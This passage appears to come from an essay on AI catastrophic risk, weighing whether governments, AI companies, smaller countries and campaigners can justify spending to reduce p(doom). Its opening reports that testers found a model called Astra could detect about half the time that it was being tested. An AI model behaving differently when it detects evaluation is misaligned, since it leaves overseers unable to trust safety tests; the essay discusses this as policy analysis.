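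An audit averts a catastrophe only if the auditor notices the danger and somebody then acts on the warning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The testers found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and they told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI released it anyway. Under the accord as it stands, a company could do the same.

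The accord is cheap, and it could lead to something stronger, since its text says that turning the commitments into law may make sense. But nothing in it slows AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and that China's leader dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

### Who can answer the objection with p(doom)?

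These governments may be able to act even if they won't. When Trump asks what the United States should do, his own reluctance is not evidence that the country can't act.

For the world as a whole, a high p(doom) nearly answers the mugging objection. AI, unlike an asteroid, can kill everyone only if somebody builds it. If all the countries and companies able to build dangerous AI decided together not to, they would remove nearly all of the risk, which is why MIRI campaigns for a worldwide halt. The missing premise, that acting would greatly reduce the risk, is then almost true by definition. The halt might still break down or require humanity to give up too much, but its chance of preventing disaster would be far higher than one in a quadrillion.

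The case for US spending also assumes that the government has some influence over the risk. It can't stop China, but it has authority over several of the leading companies and can fund research at any scale. Suppose a $10 billion programme of research and inspection would remove only a thousandth of the risk. If p(doom) is 10%, the programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting doom, which is 17 times the chance needed to justify its cost. If p(doom) is one in a million, the chance is one in a billion, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. So if the government can reduce the risk by at least a thousandth, p(doom) can determine whether it should pay. Thornley left the assumption about influence unstated when discussing the US government.

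A leading AI company is in a less certain position because it has a great deal of control over whether its own models cause a catastrophe, but very little over whether its rivals' models do. A high p(doom) gives the company a strong reason to spend more on safety if most of the danger comes from its own models. If most of it comes from others, the company also needs evidence that they will follow its example or that its research will help them.

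A country with no leading AI company can fund research or join a coalition, but it can't slow the leading companies down by itself. Like a large donor, it has to show what its contribution would add.

Citizens who lobby for a slowdown have a smaller chance of averting doom than the government they lobby. If a law would lower p(doom) by one percentage point and a campaign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it passed, the campaign has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting doom, and a single campaigner has a smaller chance than that.
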